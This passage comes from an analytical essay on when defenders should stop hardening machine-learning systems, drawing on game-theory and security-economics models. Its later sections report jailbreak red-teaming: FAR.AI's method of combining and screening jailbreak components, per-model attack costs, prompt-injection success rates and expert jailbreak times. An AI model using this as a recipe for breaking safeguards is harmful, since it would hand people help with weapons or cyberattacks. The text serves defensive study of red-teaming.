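Deterrence also depends on how much each player's moves cost. If the costs are equal, each player is in control half the time at equilibrium and spends everything it gains on moves. If the attacker's moves cost less than about 54% of the defender's, driving out the attacker costs the defender more than it is worth, even when the attacker knows how often the defender moves. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise lowering the cost of the defender's moves, for example by running servers as virtual machines that the defender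 can replace from a clean copy.

Unpredictable timing can reduce the number of moves a defender needs. In simulations, the attacker could see the defender's last move, and the attacker's moves cost twice as much as the defender's. A defender using completely random intervals had to move every 10 time units on average to keep the attacker out, for a payoff of 0.50. Waiting a fixed 12 units and then a random time averaging about 6 also kept the attacker out, and raised the payoff to 0.72.

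Some of FlipIt's assumptions favor the defender. Every move restores control completely, whereas retraining a language model may leave an old jailbreak working, in which case the defender has used resources and regained nothing. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* similarly assumes that, in a network with decoys, each rearrangement by the defender wipes out what the attacker has gradually learned about which machines are real. Defenders also can't always move when they want. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* notes that security staff must work around the business day, while attackers can act at night or at the busiest hours. If attackers can guess the maintenance schedule, the defender should plan for the stricter rate of 1/*k*.

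### Attackers who value success differently

So far, we have used the same V for every attacker. Suppose instead that 900 people value a successful attack at $200, 90 at $2,000, and 10 at $20,000. If a success costs $100, attacking pays for all 1,000. Raising the cost to $1,000 leaves 100, and raising it to $10,000 leaves 10. Each tenfold increase removes nine-tenths of the remaining attackers, but those who stay have the most to gain and may also do the most harm. The rule "stop when attack no longer pays" therefore needs to specify which attackers it covers. For example, a defender might stop when attack no longer pays for anyone who values success at less than $10,000, and deal with the rest in some other way.

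The value of the victims also varies. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that a large-scale attack has to pay on average, across everyone it targets. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates targeted attacks, which take work for each victim, from attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims of above-average value and some way to recognise them. Protection that is enough for most accounts on a service may therefore be too weak for the few that are visibly worth more.

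### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who gives up on one target may choose another. In Schechter and Smith's model, a thief robs targets one after another, and the spree may end before the thief reaches the last ones. If each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the exploit, there is only a 39% chance that it survives long enough to be used on the tenth target. An organisation can move down the list by building a reputation for detecting exploits or for passing evidence to later targets and the police.

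Moving down the list protects that organisation, but the attacker may target someone else instead, and the protection can disappear when other organisations improve their defences. Suppose a spammer with time for only one campaign could earn $500 from provider A's users and $800 from provider B's. The spammer chooses B and leaves A alone. If B then improves its filter so that its users are worth only $300, the spammer moves to A, whose own filter hasn't changed. A would have been wrong to treat the quiet period as a sign that attacking it didn't pay. A defender using this stopping rule should estimate what an attacker would earn from its own system, and repeat the estimate when similar organisations change their systems.

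Attackers can also switch targets within one system. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) criticises the basic FlipIt game for having only one resource, when real systems usually have several. A company that makes attacks through text unprofitable may still be open to attacks through images, so the rule has to hold for the cheapest route into the system.

### Attacks that one person finds and many use

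The condition V > *c*/*p* assumes that whoever pays for an attack is the only one to use it. Allodi and colleagues report that mass attackers seldom develop their own attacks and usually take them from a shared pool, often through an underground market where exploit writers rent out their work. Suppose finding an attack costs $1,000 and each of 50 people could make $100 from it. None of them would search for it alone, but someone who finds it and sells it to all 50 for $30 each makes a $500 profit, and each buyer makes $70.

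Schechter and Smith warn organisations against comparing the cost of an attack with their own losses alone. The defender should compare it with the total that all attackers could make from all the victims the attack would work on. An exploit that costs $1,000 to find is unprofitable against a single victim worth $100, but it could be profitable if 20 other organisations run the same software.

Wider use of a shared attack also gives defenders more chances to notice it and fix the vulnerability, so a seller who wants the attack to last has a reason to limit the number of buyers. Someone who publishes a jailbreak for prestige has no such reason, and everyone who reads about it can try it almost for free until the developer responds. *c*/*p* then no longer describes what most attackers spend, and how quickly the developer fixes the vulnerability matters more than how hard the attack was to find.

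### Attackers who do not count the money

Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, but they exclude terrorists, who value the damage itself and probably believe they have less to lose if caught. A state may also pay far more for access to a rival's systems than any criminal could earn from it. For attackers like these, V may be so large that no realistic amount of hardening would make *c*/*p* exceed it.

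Hardening can still limit what determined attackers achieve, because their budgets are finite. An attacker with a budget of B can make B/*c* attempts at a cost of *c* each. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(B/*c*). At $0.50 an attempt, $10,000 buys 20,000 attempts. If one attempt in 2,000 works, success is practically certain. If one in two million works, the chance is about 1%. The defender can therefore replace the profit test and stop hardening when an attacker with a stated budget has less than a stated chance of success. Choosing the budget and the acceptable chance requires judgement, and the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success if attackers learn from their failures, because *p* then rises over successive attempts.

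Attackers who do care about money have less reason to hold back when they are about to quit. By the formula for reuse, an attack that earns $100 per use and has a 5% chance of exposure each time is worth $2,000, of which $1,900 comes from later uses. A thief who plans to stay in business therefore has good reason to use it quietly, but one who is about to quit loses nothing by using it on every target at once. Attackers could therefore launch a last burst of attacks when attacking stops being profitable, so a defender who stops hardening then should keep its monitoring and repair staff in place for some time afterwards.

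## How much hardening should a defender pay for?

A defender may know how much hardening it would take to drive an attacker away and still be unwilling to pay for it. Under the marginal rule, the basic economic answer, a defender keeps hardening only as long as the next unit prevents more loss than it costs. The cost includes staff time, computation and any harm from the hardened learner's additional errors on ordinary inputs.

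### The Gordon–Loeb model

In 2002, Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave this rule a mathematical form that much later work on security spending has used. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, starts from the probability *v* that a breach will occur under current conditions and the loss L that a breach would cause. Without further spending, the expected loss is *v*L. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability of a breach from *v* to S(*z*, *v*), so the defender's net benefit is

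[*v* − S(*z*, *v*)]L − *z*.

The net benefit of spending is largest when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. If S′ is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar, the condition is −S′(*z*, *v*)L = 1. If even the first dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero.

Gordon and Loeb worked with two classes of breach function:

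- **Class I:** S(*z*, *v*) = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- **Class II:** S(*z*, *v*) = *v*^(α*z* + 1), with α > 0

The constants α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Suppose a breach would cost $1 million and its probability is 0.6/(1 + *z*/100,000), a Class I function. The table shows the effect of increasing spending.

| Spend | Breach probability | Expected loss | Spend plus expected loss | Loss prevented by the next $1,000 |
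|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $5,941 |
| $50,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $450,000 | $2,649 |
| $145,000 | 24.5% | $245,000 | $390,000 | $996 |
| $250,000 | 17.1% | $171,000 | $421,000 | $488 |

The first-order condition is 6/(1 + *z*/100,000)² = 1, which gives *z* ≈ $145,000. The defender stops there, even though the chance of a breach is still almost one in four, because further hardening would cost more than the losses it would prevent.

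For both classes, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example, this ceiling is about $221,000, and the best spend is well below it. A defender who cannot estimate α can still reject any proposal above the ceiling, if the bound applies to their breach function. Ebel and Mitra cite later proofs that it applies whenever S is log-convex in *z*, which means that the percentage of the remaining breach probability that each extra dollar removes never increases.

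Some repairs reduce risk only once they are complete. Suppose a breach would lose $1 million, and a $400,000 project would lower its probability from 60% to 10%. The project prevents $500,000 of expected loss, so it is worth doing, even though it costs two-thirds of the original expected loss, well above the 37% limit. Retraining a large model may be closer to this case than to one where risk falls smoothly with spending, since a half-trained replacement gives no protection. Ebel and Mitra mention work by Hausken in which the returns on spending first rise and then fall, and the 37% limit fails there too.

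Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should not necessarily concentrate its spending on its most vulnerable information. In Class II with α = 1/100,000, for example, the first $100,000 of spending squares the breach probability. For a breach that would lose $1 million, lowering the probability from 40% to 16% cuts the expected loss by $240,000, but lowering it from 95% to about 90% cuts the expected loss by less than $50,000. Optimal spending is about $142,000 in the first case and zero in the second. A defender whose system is almost certain to be breached may do better to replace it or take it out of service.

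### When the attacker responds

In the Gordon–Loeb model, the attacker doesn't react to the defender's spending. Ebel and Mitra's attacker buys as many attempts as are worthwhile. Here S is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the defender minimises the sum of its spending and L times the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

The next table applies their formulas to the same system, with a starting success rate of 60% per attempt and a loss of $1 million. Each row uses a different attacker's gain from a breach, given as a multiple of the cost of one attempt.

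| Attacker's gain ÷ cost of an attempt | Spend that deters | Expected loss with no hardening | Defender's best spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $531,000 | $891,000 | $531,000 |
| 16 | $890,000 | $932,000 | $890,000 |
| 18 | $1,010,000 | $939,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $5,930,000 | $989,000 | $0 |

Against the weakest attacker, the optimal spending is more than three times the $145,000 given by the Gordon–Loeb calculation, and well above the 37% ceiling. Ebel and Mitra conclude that models without a strategic attacker generally underestimate what a prudent defender should spend, and that spending close to the whole potential loss can be rational.

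But spending enough to deter the attacker isn't always best. In this example, the defender's best spend falls from $890,000 to nothing when the attacker's gain rises from 16 to 18 times the cost of an attempt. Because the attacker adjusts its number of attempts, each $1,000 of hardening lowers the chance of a breach by nearly the same amount until the attacker is deterred. If the attacker's gain is 10 times the cost of an attempt, each $1,000 prevents about $1,700 of loss, so the defender should keep spending until the attacker gives up. At 18 times, each $1,000 prevents only about $930 of loss, so the defender should spend nothing on hardening.

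With other breach functions, an intermediate level of spending can be best. Ebel and Mitra sort the defender's best decisions into "all in", which means paying for deterrence, "some" and "none". In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and brings the attacker $70,000, and each attempt costs $3,500. As the system's initial vulnerability increases, the best decision changes from "all in" to "none", and then to "some" for the most vulnerable systems.

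A small error in estimating the ratio near one of these sudden changes adds little to the defender's costs, because the options cost nearly the same where the best decision switches. If the defender prepares for a ratio of 16 and the true ratio is 18, its spending and expected loss total about $1,001,000, compared with $939,000 for doing nothing. A large error can cost much more. A defender who pays $531,000 to deter an attacker with a ratio of 10, but meets one with a ratio of 100, still has a 90% chance of a breach. The total cost is then $1.43 million, over $440,000 more than doing nothing. Ebel and Mitra point out that an adversary could exploit this by spreading false estimates of gains and losses.

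The zero in the table applies only to hardening against this attacker. The defender can still lower the attacker's gain, for example by storing less of what the attacker wants, or choose not to operate the system.

### Waiting to see where the attacks come

So far, the defender has known how hard each attack is. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010), the defender has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. The defender protects an asset against 25 possible threats and can block each one by buying the matching defence at a known cost. The attacker knows the true cost of each attack, always uses the cheapest unblocked one, and doesn't attack if even that would be unprofitable.

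The defender therefore learns from an attack which remaining threat is the weakest link, and can block that threat and wait for the next round. If nobody attacks, the defender learns that none of the remaining threats is profitable, and can stop hardening. In practice, a round without attacks is weaker evidence, since the attacker may be busy elsewhere.

The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more after each round. The asset is worth $1 million, each successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and the expected attack costs start at $15,000 and rise by $1,000 from one threat to the next.

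| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Later repairs allowed: defences bought at the start | Later repairs allowed: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, a defender with one chance to buy defences and a defender who can return later both buy 11. The cheapest remaining attack then costs the attacker $26,000, just above the $25,000 that the defender would lose. With a little uncertainty, the defender with one chance buys one more defence as insurance, while the defender who can return later buys two fewer and accepts more attacks. The second defender earns a higher return on security spending, 52.8% against 31.2%, because it buys fewer defences against attacks that nobody would have tried.

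When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance to buy defences gives up because it can't tell which are worth buying. A defender that can buy more later still buys a few at first, then uses the attacks to choose the rest. Stopping early is rational here only because the defender can start buying again.

Böhme and Moore illustrate the model with payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But fraudsters began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud that doesn't require presenting a card rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing readers that check PINs for online payments.

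Waiting for an attack can be cheaper than repairing every suspected weakness in advance. Suppose a learner has five suspected weaknesses, attackers can exploit only one of them, and the defender doesn't know which. At $20,000 per repair, repairing all five in advance costs $100,000. Waiting costs one successful attack plus one repair, so it is cheaper if the attack does less than $80,000 of damage.

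Two complications make waiting less attractive. When Böhme and Moore add large upfront costs that the defender can't recover, the defender buys more protection at the start if uncertainty is moderate. They also count only the defender's own losses, but a company that waits for an attack may save money while the delay causes losses for its customers and other companies.

The same problem affects every rule that compares a defender's spending with its own losses. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated 5,000 organisations and 50 ransomware groups. Requiring each organisation to spend at least 2% of its resources on security in every round left the organisations better off than letting each choose the spending that was best for itself. They attribute this to poor coordination. They fitted many of their inputs to published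 data, including average security spending of about 1% of resources, but had to assume how much protection organisations would get by spending more than the average, so the results support having a minimum more strongly than they support setting it at 2%.

### How good can a reactive defence be?

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues show in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that, under certain conditions, a defender who only reacts to attacks can do almost as well as one who planned with complete knowledge of the system.

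Their defender has a fixed budget to divide among the routes into a system and the connections between its parts. Spending more on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it but never closes it. In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then sees which routes the attacker used. At the start, the defender doesn't know which routes exist or what the attacker wants.

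The reactive strategy moves money gradually towards the routes that attackers have used, with larger shifts towards those that are easier to defend. It takes all past attacks into account, so one unusual attack doesn't make the defender abandon everything else. Barth and colleagues compare this strategy with the best fixed division of the same budget, chosen by someone who knows the whole system. If there are *n* routes, all equally hard to defend, and the contest lasts T rounds, the attacker's average extra profit per round against the reactive defender is at most

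B√(ln *n*/2T) + B(ln *n* + 1)/T,

where B is the budget. With 10 routes, this limit is about 14% of the budget after 100 rounds, 3.7% after 1,000 and 1.1% after 10,000. The reactive defender's disadvantage therefore disappears over time, but 100 rounds may be a long time for a company under attack.

A reactive defender can also do better than one who plans with poor information. Suppose there are eight equally defensible targets, and only one contains anything the attacker wants. If the planner doesn't know which one, they have to spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker eight times the return it would get if the whole budget went to defending the right target. The reactive defender learns which target matters by watching what the attacker does.

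Barth and colleagues' two main conditions are that no single attack can be catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget without a penalty. The defender must also notice attacks and work out how they happened, which a spam filter's operator can often do from user reports. Moving the budget is easier for some kinds of hardening than for others. A manager can assign engineers to a different problem next week, but can't recover the computation already used for adversarial training.

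The theorem helps a defender decide where to spend a budget, but not how large the budget should be. It also doesn't cover defenders who can both plan well and react quickly, though Barth and colleagues extend it to planners who revise their division of the budget a fixed number of times.

### Paying for discovery or for repair

Majumdar and Chavan ask how much a defender should spend when it can choose between finding weaknesses before attackers do and repairing them faster after an attack. Unlike their coverage theorems, this model concerns a single weakness that the defender and attackers race to find.

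The defender finds the weakness at an average rate *m*, so it needs 1/*m* units of time on average if nobody else finds it first. The attacker chooses how hard to search, which gives it a discovery rate *x*. The attacker wins the race with probability

*p* = *x*/(*x* + *m*).

If the defender wins, it closes the weakness and the race ends. If the attacker wins, it can use the system until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ units of time on average, where μ is the repair rate. The attacker gains, and the defender loses, a fixed amount per unit of time that this access lasts.

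For an attacker who has not yet begun, a little searching raises the chance of success by 1/*m* per unit of *x*, and success lasts 1/μ on average. Let θ (theta) be the attacker's gain per unit of time divided by the cost of raising *x* by one unit. Searching is worthwhile only if θ > *m*μ, so the defender can deter the attacker by raising *m*μ to θ. Doubling the speed of discovery has the same effect on the attacker's decision as doubling the speed of repair.

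If the product stays below θ, the attacker searches and succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 − √(*m*μ/θ).

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, both rates start at 1 and θ is 4. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability 1 − √(1/4) = 50% and can use the system for half a unit of time on average. The defender loses 8 per unit of time, so its expected loss is 4.

What the defender should buy depends on the price of raising the discovery and repair rates by one unit each. With these numbers, it should buy nothing if discovery costs at least 2 and repair costs at least 6. It should buy enough to deter the attacker if discovery costs no more than 1 or repair costs no more than 0.25. At other prices, it should improve discovery, repair or both, but let attacks continue. The table gives a worked example in which discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2.

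| Choice | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance that the attacker succeeds | Spend | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrent | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The defender can afford to deter the attacker here, and doing so is better than doing nothing, but stopping short of deterrence costs less. To deter at the lowest cost, the defender sets the discovery rate to √(ηθ/κ), where κ is the price of discovery and η is the price of repair, and the repair rate to θ divided by the discovery rate. This formula applies when both rates need to rise above their starting values. If repair is cheap enough, the defender should buy only faster repair, and if discovery is cheap enough, only faster discovery.

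Majumdar and Chavan also varied the attacker's search cost. They compared a defender who could improve both discovery and repair, priced at 0.6 and 1.2, with one who could improve only discovery. At a search cost of 0.25 per unit, both defenders faced a 58% chance of compromise, but the first kept the average time under attack to 0.25 units and the second to 0.58. At half that search cost, the first defender invested only in faster repair, and its total cost was 4.10, compared with 6.57 for the second. Both found deterrence worthwhile once the search cost reached 0.6, but the first spent 2.58 on it and the second 3.40. At search costs of 4 or more, neither needed to invest in anything.

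These numbers depend on chosen units and aren't calibrated to real attacks, so a defender shouldn't copy them. The more useful result is that counting successful attacks can hide an improvement. If a defender is buying both discovery and repair, and repair becomes cheaper, it should buy more repair and less discovery. The attacker then succeeds just as often, but for a shorter time.

Majumdar and Chavan's defender usually adjusts its spending gradually as prices change, whereas Ebel and Mitra's can switch between spending everything and spending nothing. The best amount depends largely on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk. A moderate amount can be best when the first improvements in discovery reduce the risk more than later ones do. If every dollar helps equally until the attacker quits, spending only part of what it takes to reach that point makes little sense. To find out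 which case applies, a defender could compare the results of successive rounds of hardening.

### When one success can't be undone

Waiting makes sense only if the defender can survive the first attack and learn from it. With the five suspected weaknesses, waiting is cheaper only if an attack does less than $80,000 of damage. If an attack would do $10 million of damage, the defender should repair all five in advance, even knowing that four of the repairs are unnecessary. Barth and colleagues also make an exception for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned. Their reactive defender spends nothing on a route until an attacker has used it, so the first attack along each route meets no resistance.

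Faster repair is also less valuable when the attacker gains everything at the moment of success. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the harm grows with the time until repair. But someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon from a language model keeps them after the developer fixes the safeguard. The repair rate doesn't affect this attacker's decision, so the defender can deter the attacker only by finding the weakness first or by making the search harder. Quick repair can still stop other people from repeating the attack, but it can't replace prevention.

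The marginal rule still gives a stopping point for very large losses. In the Gordon–Loeb example, raising the loss from $1 million to $1 billion increases the best spend from $145,000 to about $7.6 million and reduces the breach probability to 0.8%. Spending rises only about 53-fold because each further reduction in risk is more expensive. The defender must still decide whether a 0.8% chance of losing $1 billion is acceptable. The rule can't settle this because it assumes that the defender cares only about the average loss and would treat that chance as equivalent to a certain loss of $8 million.

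By testing, the defender can learn what to repair without first suffering a loss. If testers can find out for $15,000 which of the five weaknesses attackers can exploit, the defender pays $35,000 for the test and one repair. That is cheaper than repairing all five, and cheaper than waiting for an attack if the attack would do more than $15,000 of damage. The defender then has to decide when to stop testing.

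### When to end a round of tests

Suppose testers have made 500 attempts to fool a learner and recorded each type of failure they found. Some types appeared many times, and 10 appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types seen once to estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new type:

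chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of attempts = 10/500 = 2%.

This works because any one of the 500 attempts, had it come last, would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt had produced that type. That is true of exactly 10 attempts, so if all the attempts come from the same source, the next one should have about a 10 in 500 chance of revealing a new type. The 500 includes attempts that the learner handled correctly, but only types seen exactly once count toward the 10.

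The defender can now apply the marginal rule to testing. If an attempt costs $20 and finding a new type saves an average of $2,000 after paying for the repair, testing should continue while the chance of finding a new type is above 1%. At a 2% chance, the next attempt is worth 2% × $2,000 = $40, so the defender should continue. Suppose that after 2,000 attempts, only 8 types have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance is then 0.4% and another attempt is worth $8, so the defender should stop.

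The estimate is rough when it depends on a small count. If the number of failure types seen once varies roughly as random counts usually do, a count of 10 in 500 attempts is compatible with a true chance from about 1% to 3.7%. A count of zero doesn't prove that no failures remain. If undiscovered failures had a combined chance of 0.6% per attempt, 500 attempts would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

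How testers define a type and when engineers make repairs can both distort the result. If testers count every wording of the same jailbreak as a separate type, almost every failure will be new and testing will seem endless. If they put all jailbreaks in one category, testing will seem complete after the second success. A type should therefore cover roughly the failures that one repair would fix. If engineers repair each failure as soon as testers find it, that type can't appear again, and the number of types seen once stays too high. It is better to test one unchanged version, repair the failures together, and start a new count for the next version.

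Finding some failures also saves far more than finding others, which an average doesn't show. If another attempt has a 0.4% chance of finding a new failure, it is worth $8 when the average saving is $2,000 and $4,000 when it is $1 million. A defender who fears rare, severe failures should estimate their chance and value separately from those of other failures, even though there will be few examples to count.

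The biggest problem is that attackers don't choose their attempts the way testers do. They look for failures the testers missed, learn from their own attempts and copy methods that worked elsewhere. If testers try only misspelled words, they will eventually stop finding new failures and their Good–Turing estimate will fall towards zero, even though a spammer who puts the message in an image will get through on the first attempt.

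Attackers may also make far more attempts than the testers. Even if they sampled the same way, and each attempt had a constant 0.1% chance of finding a new failure, 5,000 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. A low estimate of the chance per attempt is therefore a good reason to stop paying the same testers to use the same methods. The defender should pay a different team to try something else before treating the low estimate as a reason to stop hardening.

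## How can the attacker's cost be estimated?

A defender who wants to stop hardening a system once attacking it is no longer profitable has to estimate *c*/*p*, the average cost of one success. Attackers don't publish what they spend, so defenders and outside testers attack the system themselves and record the resources they use. Their results come in different units and are much easier to interpret when an attack succeeds than when none does.

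### Queries, dollars and hours

| Unit | What testers count | What the figure usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Inputs sent to the learner | The price of each query and the work of writing it |
| Computing | Processor time for the search | Human skill |
| Dollars | The bill for the search | Tools and knowledge that the testers already had |
| Expert hours | Time a skilled person needs | Differences in skill, and tools built beforehand |
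| Bounty | The price at which someone hands over a working attack | People who never saw the offer or could sell for more elsewhere |

The unit used to measure an attacker's cost can change how effective a repair appears. Suppose an attacker sends 2,000 queries at $0.05 each and spends six hours writing them. The queries cost $100, and at $100 an hour the labour costs $600. A repair that doubles the number of queries but not the labour raises the total from $700 to $800. A defender who counted only queries would think the attack's cost had doubled.

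A bounty is a reward that the defender offers for a working attack. If someone claims a $10,000 bounty, they probably expected to spend less than that, so the claim gives a rough upper limit on the attacker's cost. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody capable tried.

Other testers fix the number of attempts and report how often the attacker succeeds. The startup Gray Swan does this for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model processes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. These figures rank the models, but a real attacker can make more than 15 attempts.

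The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a framework for grading jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It grades a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use, but a defender can't compare a grade of 2 with the money an attacker would make. The draft also grades what the attacker gains over other available tools. This helps estimate V, the value of a success, because a jailbreak that gives no more help than an unprotected model is worth little.

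### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates in dollars the cost of breaking several leading language models. The team started with 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Each combination is a candidate universal jailbreak.

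The testers also wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it gets harmful answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain. To save money, the testers first tried every candidate on 8 requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72.

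Automated graders decided which answers were harmful. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. The jailbreak counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The price estimate assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and is careful with money. This attacker picks candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests and drops any that fail on more than half. Survivors get a full test of 103 requests, counting the first 8. That is roughly the number needed to distinguish a candidate that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

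price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

If a share *s* of candidates survives the first 8 requests, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate. Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 5% of candidates survive, and 10 in 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker then makes 12.75 attempts per candidate and tries 100 candidates on average, which costs about $25. The last factor allows for the possibility that the 10 successes are variations on one idea, and so a single weakness. If it equals 2, the cost rises to $51. Without the 8-request screen, that $51 search would cost $412.

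The table gives the results from July 2026 for the flagship models of four companies.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

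These averages cover all five domains, and an attacker who needs a jailbreak for a particular domain pays more. On Grok 4.5, the price ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. A defender concerned only with biological weapons therefore can't use the random search results to rank the models, despite the hundredfold gap in their overall prices.

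Expert guidance made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. If every candidate costs the same to test, someone with the red-teamer's list would need about a twelfth of the random searcher's budget to find a universal one on Grok, and a twenty-sixth on Gemini. The two methods did best on the same combinations of model and domain, so the red-teamer mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

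The dollar figures cover the companies' charges for queries, but not the work of building the toolkit. They also depend on what the attacker is assumed to do. If the attacker skips the 8-request screen, the median price across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stays the same, and Timm and colleagues recommend that anyone who lacks their tools use the prices mainly for comparison.

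The test also excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Such attacks cost more, but they can work on well-defended models where fixed attacks fail. An attacker who doesn't mind which model they use can avoid the models that are expensive to attack and pay $58.

### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets Version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques lets an attacker reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several companies already block these techniques with publicly described defences, so a developer whose model fails the standard knows that better protection is possible.

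A developer should keep hardening a model that fails the standard, but passing isn't a sufficient reason to stop. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm, and Timm and colleagues plan to expand it as attacks improve. A developer also has to repeat the test for each version of the model. Testing with expert guidance found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in every other domain.

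### How long people need

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much more human time an attack takes after a system is hardened. Their learner was a filter for a program that continues stories. The filter had to block any sentence in which a character gets hurt, and contractors tried to write such sentences that it would miss. Over three rounds, the researchers added nearly 19,000 examples from attacks to the training data. They also gave some contractors a tool that suggested wording changes.

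The table gives the average time to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Contractors | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the attack time both with and without the tool, but using the tool saved attackers most of the added time. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the hardened filter, only 6 minutes more than a contractor without it had needed to beat the original. A defender who had measured attack times only without the tool would have overestimated the protection.

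Ordinary performance hardly changed. The original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences in ordinary test data. When people compared filtered with unfiltered stories, they preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time before the training and 49.4% after it, where 50% means no loss of quality. But both filters rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The same rejection rate would be much more harmful in a chatbot, which can't replace a user's question the way a story generator can write another sentence without the reader noticing.

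The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long experts take to jailbreak current language models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies also reports that breaking safeguards against biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

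These times don't form a single trend, because they concern different models and kinds of harm. At $200 an hour, six hours of work costs $1,200. But the times come from a team with its own automated tools and about two years of experience, so a newcomer would probably need far longer.

The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on two of the four models it tested. Both results can be right, because the institute's experts adapt their attacks and FAR.AI's program didn't. Their definitions also differ, since Davies's requires that a universal jailbreak support a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, while FAR.AI measures the share of separate requests that succeed.

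### Attack cost and training cost

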